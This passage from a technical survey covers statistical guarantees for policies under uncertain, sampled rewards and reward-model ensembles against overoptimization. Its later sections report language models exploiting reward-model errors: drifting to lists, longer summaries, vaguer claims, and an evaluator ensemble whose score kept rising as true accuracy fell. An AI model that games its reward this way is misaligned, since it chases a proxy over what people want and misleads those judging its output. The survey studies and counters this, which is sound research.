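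Pick-to-Learn is a way of wrapping an arbitrary training algorithm so that the bound applies. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives pseudo-code for classifiers. For sampled rewards and a target return fixed in advance, it would work like this:

1. Start with an untrained policy and an empty training set.
2. Find the sampled reward outside the training set under which the policy falls furthest below the target.
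3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add that reward to the training set, train on the set and go back to step 2.

A reward that was never picked was never the worst at any stage, so leaving it out would not have changed any of the picks. The counting proof needs only this property. It bounds the probability that the procedure would pick a new draw, and the final policy misses the target under a new draw with at most that probability. If the procedure stops after picking ten of 1,000 rewards, the policy misses the target under a new draw with probability at most 2.2%, regardless of how many weights it has.

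*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method because it uses all the data both to design a controller and to certify it. But it needs a training run for every pick, and each run has to be repeatable. It also has to stop after few picks, because a policy that needs 500 of the 1,000 rewards gets a limit above 50%.

### Testing a frozen policy

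With sampled rewards, it is usually simpler to freeze the policy and the level t, draw M new rewards from the posterior and check whether the policy reaches t under each of them. The formula for a policy fixed in advance then applies, so 59 draws without a failure certify, at 95% confidence, a failure probability of at most 5%, and 299 certify at most 1%. The bound holds regardless of how large the policy is, how its designers trained it or whether training converged. Many reward-model ensembles have only five members, and five draws without a failure would certify a failure probability of at most 45%.

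The test can also allow some failures. With one failure, 93 draws are enough to certify the 5% bound, and with two failures, 124 are enough. The 2008 theorem gave the same numbers for d = 2 and d = 3, because both calculations use the same binomial sum.

Much of the work on complexity is motivated by problems where each scenario is a measurement that is hard to obtain, such as a patient's heart trace or a day of electricity demand, so setting data aside for a test leaves less for the design. Posterior draws take only computing time, and checking a draw takes little computation compared with using it in the optimization. If we know the policy's expected feature counts, each check is one weighted sum. Otherwise we can score one set of trajectories under all M rewards, as PG-BROIL does, but the returns are then estimates, and the certificate must also account for their error.

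If the policy fails and its designers retrain it, they need a new test set, and each round gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. A simple remedy is to allot half of β to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds β. For ε = β = 0.05, the first three tests then require 72, 94 and 107 draws without a failure. A test also only checks a given policy and doesn't show the designers how to find one that passes.

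### Alternating design and test

*Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2017) combines the two steps. Each round draws N new scenarios, solves the program and tests the solution on a separate, larger set of draws. The procedure stops if the share of failures is at most ε′, a threshold set below ε. Otherwise it discards everything and starts again.

Repeated rounds allow N to be much smaller than the theorem requires for a single attempt. Suppose N is so small that the theorem only guarantees a good solution with probability 0.6. With a perfect test, the expected number of rounds is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the probability of needing more than 23 is below 10⁻⁹. But as N falls further, the chance of success in each round approaches zero and the expected number of rounds grows without bound.

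One of Calafiore's examples involved steering an uncertain system to a target state, with 11 decision variables, ε = 0.005 and β = 10⁻¹². A single attempt required 10,440 scenarios and took 2,790 seconds. The repeated version used 2,000 scenarios for design and 63,000 for testing, with ε′ = 0.0035. The theoretical upper bound on its average number of rounds was 9.6, but in 100 trials it averaged 1.27 and never took more than four. The average time was 224 seconds. Solving the program took about 173 seconds and testing on 63,000 draws took about three, so checking a scenario takes much less time than optimizing over it.

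The limit on the number of rounds comes from the convex theorem, so it doesn't apply to neural policies. One can still alternate training and testing, but there is no guarantee that any policy will ever pass. A policy that does pass has a valid certificate if the confidence budget covers all the rounds.

### Sampled Markov decision processes

Researchers in formal verification have used scenario bounds for agents whose whole environment is uncertain. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, let both transition probabilities and rewards depend on random parameters and found that a few thousand samples give good bounds. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, revised the method and corrected an error in the earlier bounds. Their main example is a drone delivering a payload across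 a valley in weather described by 900 random parameters.

The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters. The drone's operators are assumed to observe the weather before take-off, so every sampled MDP can have its own strategy. The only decision variable left is the performance level, so d = 1. The result is the probability that some strategy succeeds on a random day, not a certificate for a single policy. In the two-route example, a robot that could inspect the terrain first would earn 10 with probability 0.9 and 6 otherwise, which no single policy chosen before the inspection can do.

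For a fixed performance level, the scenario bound in Badings and colleagues is also looser than necessary. If 20 of 100 sampled MDPs fail, it certifies a success probability of at least 0.654 at 90% confidence. Each sample is an independent trial with the same chance of success, so the ordinary binomial calculation applies and gives a lower bound of about 0.74.

Later work returns to the problem of finding one policy for all environments. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) uses the scenario approach to compute a single policy and bound the probability that it violates its specification in a new environment. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) covers a harder case, in which the agent can't see the parameters of the sampled environments and has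 to estimate each environment from experience. It gives a single guarantee for the policy's performance in unseen environments that accounts for both the uncertainty about which environment comes next and the estimation error in each sampled one.

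## What the certificate says about the true reward

The violation probability V concerns one more draw from the posterior. The true reward is what the designer or user wants, not a sample, so the certificate applies to it only if the posterior describes it correctly.

### The true reward as one more draw

Suppose the prior and the likelihood are both right, so that the true reward R* comes from the prior and people's demonstrations or preferences follow the likelihood. Given the data, R* then has the posterior distribution, just like each sampled reward, and is independent of the draws. R* and the N draws are therefore exchangeable. The argument that bounded the average violation, in which one of N+1 rewards is set aside, works with R* as that reward:

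$$\Pr\big[\text{return}(\pi,R^*)<t\big]\ \le\ \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

With d = 2 and 93 draws, the bound is 0.021. The pair ε = β = 0.05 gives a looser bound of almost 0.10, because the certificate can be wrong with probability 0.05, and even when it is right, a violation can still occur with probability 0.05.

One way to interpret the 0.021 is to imagine many designers who supplied the same data and whose real intentions are distributed according to the posterior. If each runs the procedure, on average at most 2.1% get a policy that falls short of its certified return.

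The bound holds on average over samples, and it may not hold among only the samples that lead the robot to a particular action. With 29 draws, the two-route robot has a bound of 2/30, or 0.067. It takes the short route only if all 29 draws are harmless, which happens in 4.7% of samples. In those cases the terrain is harmful with probability 0.1, which exceeds the bound. Calafiore mentions a general result of this kind, that the draws supporting a solution do not by themselves give a guarantee conditional on those draws.

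Calafiore also extends the average bound to programs that discard r draws, where it becomes (r+d)/(N+1). The true reward can cause a violation only if, when added as an extra draw, it would be discarded or help determine the policy. The bound requires that removing any other draw leaves the policy unchanged, which not every removal rule guarantees. With 200 draws, 23 removals and d = 2, the bound is 0.124.

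Control engineers have used the same argument for unknown physical systems. In *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023) draw possible systems from a posterior and certify a control plan against them. They explicitly assume that the real system is a sample from the prior, which they consider not particularly restrictive because the form of the model is often known from physics. The assumption is much more doubtful for rewards, because no comparable theory gives the form of what people want.

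### When the posterior is wrong

Let P be the posterior that the sampler uses and Q the distribution that R* really has given the data. The total variation distance ρ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The policy returns less than t" is an event, so

$$\Pr_Q[\text{return}<t]\ \le\ V+\rho .$$

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) has a theorem with the same additive term for guarantees based on calibration data. If ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the true reward can violate the certificate with probability 0.15. Drawing more rewards reduces V but does not change ρ.

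A different bound is available if Q never makes a hypothesis more than c times as probable as P does. Then

$$\Pr_Q[\text{return}<t]\ \le\ c\,V .$$

*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2024) studies this case. Here more draws do help, because certifying a violation probability of at most ε/c under P guarantees one of at most ε under Q. For d = 2, ε = β = 0.05 and c = 10, the robot needs 947 draws instead of 93. The total variation distance between two such distributions can be as large as 0.9, which would make the additive bound too loose to be useful.

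Both bounds can be exact. Suppose the true probability that the terrain is harmful is 0.3 and the posterior probability is 0.1, so ρ = 0.2 and c = 3. A robot that takes the short route has V = 0.1, and both bounds equal the true value, 0.3.

Errors in the prior have a limited effect on c. If every prior probability is right to within a factor of 2, then c is at most 4, because the hypothesis itself contributes one factor of 2 and the rescaling that makes the posterior sum to one contributes another. Errors in the likelihood accumulate, because each observation multiplies in another one. If the likelihood of every observation is right to within a factor of 1.1, c can reach 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, after ten observations and about 14,000 after fifty. These are worst cases, in which all the errors point in the same direction, but a systematic mistake about how people behave produces such errors.

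### A wrong model of the human

The two-route robot assumes that guides mostly avoid harmful terrain. Suppose they actually wear protective boots and cross harmful and harmless terrain alike with probability 0.9. Their crossings then provide no evidence about the terrain, so the correct probability of harm stays at 0.5. But the robot still lowers its estimate to 0.1 after one crossing and to 0.000017 after five.

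After five crossings, a sample of 93 rewards almost never includes the harmful hypothesis. The robot takes the short route, and V is far below ε under its posterior, but the robot still loses 20 with probability one half. Neither more draws nor a smaller β would reveal the problem, and more demonstrations make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. The robot fails in a similar way if the second guide follows the first and it counts the two crossings as independent evidence.

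### A hypothesis space without the true reward

If the true reward is not among the hypotheses, P gives it probability zero. The ratio c is then infinite and the total variation distance can be 1, so neither bound is useful.

The certificate can still be approximately right if some hypothesis R′ is close to the true reward. The discounted visit frequencies add up to 1/(1−γ), so if R′ differs from the true reward by at most η in every state and action, the two returns differ by at most η/(1−γ) for any policy. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, this is 5 units of return, so a policy that reaches t under R′ reaches at least t−5 under the true reward. Whether the policy reaches t under R′ again depends on the posterior, which has to give enough weight to R′ or to similar hypotheses.

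The certificate doesn't help if the hypotheses omit an important feature, as when a terrain classifier has no class for lava. Every sampled reward then gives the missing feature a weight of zero, and the program treats this agreement the same as agreement based on evidence. More data usually makes the posterior concentrate on whichever available hypothesis predicts the data best, even if all of them are wrong. Reward models trained on similar data can also share a mistake in this way.

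### Draws from a Markov chain

Even if the posterior is correct, the draws may not come from it exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers build each draw from the previous one. Their draws are correlated and follow the posterior only in the long run, and the early ones depend on the starting point.

Lefringhausen and colleagues discard the chain's initial draws, called the burn-in, and then keep only every k-th draw, with k chosen so that the remaining draws show little correlation. They assume these draws are independent, and acknowledge that they have no guarantee of how long the burn-in must be. *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (2025) also uses draws from such a chain directly as scenarios.

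Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, claims that sample sizes derived from learning theory for independent scenarios hold unchanged for dependent ones. This can't be true in general. Suppose a sampler draws one reward and returns N copies. Each copy has the right distribution, but a fixed policy that misses its target with posterior probability one half still passes all N checks half the time, however large N is. The proof appears to fail where it swaps individual draws with independent copies, which changes the joint distribution when the draws are dependent.

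A valid result has to account for how fast the chain forgets where it was. Let m(g) be the total variation distance between the posterior and the chain's distribution g steps after a known state, averaged over that state. Berbee's coupling lemma, which *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) describes for blocks of dependent data, lets us pair N draws taken g steps apart with N independent draws so that the two sets are identical except with probability at most N·m(g). If the chain has converged before the first of these draws, the certificate therefore satisfies

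$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]\ \le\ \beta+N\,m(g).$$

For example, suppose m(g) is at most $e^{-0.01g}$. Keeping the extra term below 0.005 with N = 93 requires a gap of 983 steps, or about 91,000 steps in total. This fits the general experience, described in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, that matching a bound for independent data multiplies the number of observations needed by roughly the mixing time. The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs to get close to its long-run distribution.

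The mixing time is usually unknown, and low correlation between draws can be misleading. A chain might explore many versions of the harmless hypothesis quickly but switch to the harmful one only once in 100,000 steps. A run of 10,000 steps will probably contain no switch, and its draws will look almost independent. In effect, the sampler draws from a posterior without the harmful hypothesis, so ρ = 0.1.

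*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2015) notes that many of the difficulties disappear if one can restart the chain at will. This is normally possible with a posterior sampler because it is software. One can run N separate chains with fresh randomness, start each at an independent draw from the same widely spread distribution, and keep only the last state of each. These N draws are exactly independent. Their common distribution may still be some distance ρ from the posterior, but the bound V + ρ covers that, and ρ now enters once instead of N times. This requires N burn-ins, which can run in parallel.

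### Rare disasters

A hypothesis with posterior probability p is missing from N independent draws with probability $(1-p)^N$. For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this probability is 0.37, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 2,995 draws.

The certificate still holds when the sample misses a hypothesis. A policy that fails only under the missing hypothesis has V = 0.001, far below a tolerance of 0.05. But V, like the percentile criterion, doesn't measure how bad the failure is. Suppose the short route is worth 10 with probability 0.999 and −20,000 with probability 0.001, for an average of about −10. With 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that the sample misses the loss and the worst-case program chooses the short route. Replacing the minimum with CVaR or the average return wouldn't help in those cases, because both account only for losses that appear in the sample.

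Under some conditions, a bound on the probability of a violation also limits its size. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* bounds both for large enough samples, and *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) uses this idea to bound how good the sampled solution is. Bounding the size requires some link between severity and probability. For example, if a single weight is uncertain and uniformly distributed over an interval, the return changes linearly along the interval. With V = 0.005, the violating weights fill 0.5% of the interval at one end, so the shortfall is at most 0.5% of the range of possible returns. With five independent, equally important weights, the same V allows a shortfall of 18% of the range, because only a tiny fraction of the probability lies near the worst corner. If the disaster is an isolated hypothesis, with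 no milder versions nearby, V does not limit the size of the shortfall.

Designers can add a harmful hypothesis to the program as a fixed constraint instead of relying on the sampler to draw it, but only if they have thought of the disaster it describes in advance. The constraint does not depend on the draws, so 93 draws still suffice for the rest of the posterior.

### Guarantees for a neighbourhood of posteriors

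If we doubt the posterior, we can require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution close to it. *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems* (Erdoğan and Iyengar, 2005) calls this an ambiguous chance constraint and measures closeness with the Prohorov metric. If two distributions are within η in this metric, we can pair their draws so that paired draws are at most η apart, except with probability about η.

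Their method draws rewards from the central distribution and requires the policy to reach t under every reward within η of a draw. If this fails for a new draw with probability at most ε−η, and pairing fails with probability at most η, the constraint holds with tolerance ε for every distribution in the neighbourhood. Replacing ε with ε−η increases the number of draws needed. With d = 2, ε = β = 0.05 and η = 0.02, the 2008 theorem requires 157 draws instead of 93.

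Madhusudanarao and Singh object that the sampled problem is intractable in general, because each draw now stands for infinitely many constraints. Erdoğan and Iyengar reply in effect that suitable norms make it easy, and for rewards that are weighted sums of features they are right. The worst weights within a distance η of $w_i$ lower the return by η times the length of the vector of expected feature counts, so the program becomes

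$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ w_i^\top\mu(\pi)\;-\;\eta\,\lVert\mu(\pi)\rVert_2 ,$$

which is a second-order cone program.

This handles a true reward slightly outside the hypothesis space and a slightly inaccurate posterior. It can't handle the case of the guides with boots, where the correct probability of harm differs from the robot's by 0.4 or more and ε−η is negative. The metric also uses one number both as a distance between weights and as a probability, so measuring rewards in different units changes which distributions count as close.

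Other definitions of closeness lead to problems of varying difficulty. For rewards that can take any real value, Nguyen and colleagues obtain second-order cone programs when the neighbourhood is based on a φ-divergence. The φ-divergences are a family of measures of how much the probabilities of two distributions differ, and they include total variation (*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). For the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, Nguyen and colleagues obtain a mixed-integer program.

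If designers have several specific models of the human in mind, they can guard against all of them at once, though not against models they haven't thought of. For finite sets of hypotheses and candidate distributions, Madhusudanarao and Singh derive the sampling distribution that needs the fewest draws. It minimizes c by drawing each hypothesis in proportion to the highest probability that any candidate gives it. After one crossing, the probability of harm is 0.1 under the robot's original model and 0.5 under the model with boots. The highest probabilities are therefore 0.9 for harmless and 0.5 for harmful, so c = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Sampling the harmful hypothesis with probability 0.5/1.4, or 0.36, certifies the 5% tolerance under both models with 131 draws.

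Distributionally robust methods can also protect the average return. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) describes uncertainty by nested sets, each with a confidence level, and maximizes the expected return under the worst distribution consistent with those levels. If the short route is worth between 8 and 12 with probability at least 0.9, and never less than −20, the worst distribution puts probability 0.9 on 8 and 0.1 on −20. The average is then 5.2, so the robot takes the detour. The paper shows that the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with a single uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the approach to more general sets of distributions.

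Unlike the chance constraint, a worst-case average accounts for the size of the loss. In the original two-route example, the short route averages 7, and moving a probability of ρ from harmless to harmful lowers that average by 30ρ. The robot switches to the detour once it allows for an error of more than 1/30 in the posterior. If the possible loss were larger, it would switch at a smaller error.

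### Taking the worst case over a list

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It selects models in descending order of posterior probability, rather than at random, until they cover a fixed share q of the posterior, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over the selected models.

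Applied to reward hypotheses, this method satisfies the chance constraint with ε = 1−q, because the policy reaches t under every hypothesis on the list and the rest have a total probability below 1−q. The guarantee holds with certainty, so there is no β, and it doesn't depend on the number of decision variables. The drawback compared with the percentile criterion is that the agent always gives up the least probable hypotheses, even if giving up others would allow a much better policy.

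The agent also has a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. The agent defers to the mentor with some probability when the mentor's policy might do much better than its own. It always defers when every policy's worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

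Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event whose occurrence a program in a suitable complexity class can detect. Let w be the prior probability of the true world-model. Consider a second model that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and let its prior probability be a times w. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, other than through an action the mentor chose, is at most

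$$\frac{1-q}{a\,w}.$$

The proof uses the fact that no data can separate the two models before the event, so the second model's posterior probability is always *a* times that of the first. As long as this exceeds 1−q, the second model is on the list. Any policy that would immediately cause the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The second model can drop off the list only if the true model's posterior probability falls very low, and the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k.

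This covers disasters that the designers never described, which the fixed constraint could not do. But it requires a very long list. With w = 0.01 and a = 0.001, keeping the probability below 5% requires q = 0.9999995. Random sampling would also require many draws, since a hypothesis with a probability of 0.00001 needs about 300,000 to appear with 95% confidence. Cohen and Hutter point out that w becomes less of a problem if the mentor first acts alone for a while, because the true model gains probability during that time.

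The agent still relies on the true world-model being in its set. This is a mild assumption if the set contains every computable world-model, but ranking them is then intractable, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. A designer with a few hundred reward hypotheses can rank them easily and solve the worst case as a linear program, but the true reward is much less likely to be one of them.

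## Training language models on the lowest score in an ensemble

Developers of language models usually train a neural network, the reward model, to predict human judgements about which of two responses is better. They rarely have a posterior over rewards that they can sample from, but some train several reward models and optimize the language model against the lowest score. This resembles the sampled worst-case program with a very small N, except that developers normally take a separate minimum for each response.

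### From preferences to a policy

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked one response as better. The standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

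$$\Pr[y_1\text{ preferred}]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}.$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a preference probability of 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the preferences don't determine each reward model's zero point, just as the data didn't for sampled rewards. Here the zero point can even vary from prompt to prompt. To make a minimum over several models meaningful, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all the models towards a common zero point.

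The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-(\text{KL weight})\times \text{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0\big),$$

where π₀ is the initial model and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from the initial ones. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(score / KL weight) and rescales. In practice, developers approximate it with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the model in small steps.

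### How overoptimization appears

Suppose one in a thousand of the initial model's responses has a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, scoring these responses 10 and all others 0. The best policy gives a flawed response 0.7% of the time with a KL weight of 5, 13% with a weight of 2, and 96% with a weight of 1. Best-of-n sampling selects a flawed response whenever the sample contains one, which happens in 1% of cases for n = 10 and 63% for n = 1,000.

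A real reward model also scores many ordinary responses correctly, so true quality normally rises at first. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the learned reward still rises but true quality falls. If a second reward model scores the flawed responses −1, training on the lower of the two scores makes them rarer than they were initially, but if it scores them 10 like the first, taking the minimum changes nothing.

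To detect overoptimization, researchers need a measure of true quality, but human judges are expensive. Many use a setup that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. It labels the training pairs for smaller reward models and later scores the optimized responses.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If five members score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the mean is 1 and the minimum is −3. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives −1.

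They argue that taking the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This condition only guarantees that the true reward is at least as high as the minimum, so the true reward could still fall from 8 to 5 while the minimum rises from 1 to 4. The condition also has to hold for every response the policy might produce, although a different member can satisfy it each time.

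The three rules are closely related, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with low scores but pays a price τ per unit of KL divergence from equal weights. For m members, the resulting score is

$$-\tau\,\ln\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big).$$

This approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ approaches zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus 1/(2τ) times the variance, which is exact if the scores are Gaussian. For the five scores above and τ = 0.25, the exact formula gives −2.6 but the variance formula gives −7, which is lower than any member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five members, with a relative error of about 71%.

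For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL weight, so developers don't have to choose the multiple of the variance. At a KL weight of 0.01, the multiple would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used with that weight. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether their default would work.

### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues were the first to study systematically whether ensembles counter overoptimization in language models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their reward models had 44 million. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

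In best-of-n sampling, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed overoptimization up to n = 12,500. The mean did equally well with clean labels but led to overoptimization with noisy ones. All the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy labels.

Little of this gain comes from taking the minimum. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the response chosen by the minimum beat a single reward model's choice 58.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the variance penalty and 57.8% for the mean. These differences are smaller than the variation between the single models used for comparison.

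Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. One likely reason reinforcement learning was harder is that it moves the policy much further from its starting point. Best-of-12,500 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4, while some PPO runs exceeded 150, although the two figures were calculated differently.

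The researchers also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. A policy trained on the mean therefore drifted towards responses that only some members overrated, an error that using the lowest score can penalize.

Selecting the most robust member in advance would be difficult. In one set of five reward models, optimizing against the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. Going from three members to four improved results noticeably, but a fifth added little.

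All of these results depend on using the gold model's score as the definition of quality. If the gold model overrates a certain style, responses in that style count as good in the experiment.

### Different pretraining helps more than different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. They grouped these into ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

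The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models' accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they made the same choice only 26% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% if it was the same. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to which unusual responses it will overrate.

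The table gives results for the largest reward models. Each figure is the share of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than a response from the initial model.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
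| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat a single model in every case. The mean did better still, except on summaries with the smallest reward models, where the minimum was slightly ahead. The minimum's results were close to those for the mean minus one standard deviation. This is plausible because the lowest of five independent draws from a Gaussian distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

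These results don't necessarily contradict those of Coste and colleagues. Best-of-64 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.2, and in the earlier study the minimum beat the mean because it resisted overoptimization at much larger n. Eisenstein and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning, which reaches larger divergences, but they report its results only for the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

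In those runs, ensembles delayed overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models on summaries, lowering the KL weight from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of five models with different pretraining. With the largest reward models, the same change raised the score for both. But a second evaluator, a language model that had not seen the preference data, found more overoptimization than the first. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble can share the ensemble's errors and so overrate the result.

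### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the responses that were unrelated to quality. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data, but about half of the responses after reinforcement learning on the mean score of five differently pretrained reward models. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

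The researchers conclude that ensembles can't prevent these changes because all members reward them. This is convincing for summary length, which grew under every member individually. It is less clear for lists, whose share reached one half under only three of the five members. Training on the lowest score might have kept that share lower if the other two members gave lists lower scores, but nobody tested this.

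According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that when the reward models in an ensemble shared a pretrained model, their disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. They also found that using this disagreement to decide which comparisons to ask people about worked no better than choosing at random.

An ensemble can fail even when its members come from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on mathematics, with the average judgement of four evaluators from different model families as its reward. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgement kept rising. One evaluator was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit. The experiment used the mean,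 which one badly mistaken member can raise, so it doesn't show that the minimum would have failed too.

### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble multiplies the memory and computation needed to score each response, and pretraining each member separately takes far more computation. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduce this overhead by giving three reward models a shared body and separate final layers. They train the language model on the minimum of the three outputs. In PPO with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this did about as well as the minimum over three complete models. The shared version also needed one pass through the preference data instead of three.

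An intermediate option is to freeze one body and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each member. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such methods vary only the fine-tuning, so members still share any errors from pretraining. The success of the shared body doesn't show that these shared errors are harmless, because the full ensemble it was compared with also varied only the fine-tuning.

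Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, merge the ensemble members into one network. They copy parts of a language model into eight "experts", train them together on preferences, and then average the experts' weights. Scoring a response therefore takes no more compute than it does with an ordinary reward model. In PPO with 1.1-billion-parameter models, the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty, though its gold scores still declined after peaking.

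The gold model in this test was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models it evaluated, so it may have missed errors they shared. The baseline was also weak. On one set of dialogue comparisons, the ordinary reward model agreed with people 44.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. The three ensemble rules reached between 54.6% and 55.0%, and the best merged model reached 57.6%.

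### Pessimism without an ensemble

Disagreement among ensemble members is an unreliable warning of error if they can all be wrong together. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead use a single reward model and measure how unfamiliar a response is. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score before choosing the best of n responses.

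They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter language model, after training the second network on responses to GSM8K training problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1%. The method also helped on two other sets of problems, but on those the penalty worked better alone. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy at n = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with both and 22.1% with the penalty alone.

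Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But the answer also lacked the required final line, which made it unusual regardless of its reasoning. The method works less well if the network predicts activations too accurately, because its predictions are then accurate for strange responses too. The penalty also lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad, just as the Lavaland robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

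### A guarantee for the mean

The first three rules came with little theory about how they affect the final policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) includes some theory for the mean. It compares the best policy under the KL-penalized objective when the reward is learned with the best policy when the reward is the true one. If both rewards are bounded, using the learned reward lowers the true reward by at most a constant times the learned reward's root-mean-square error on the initial model's responses.

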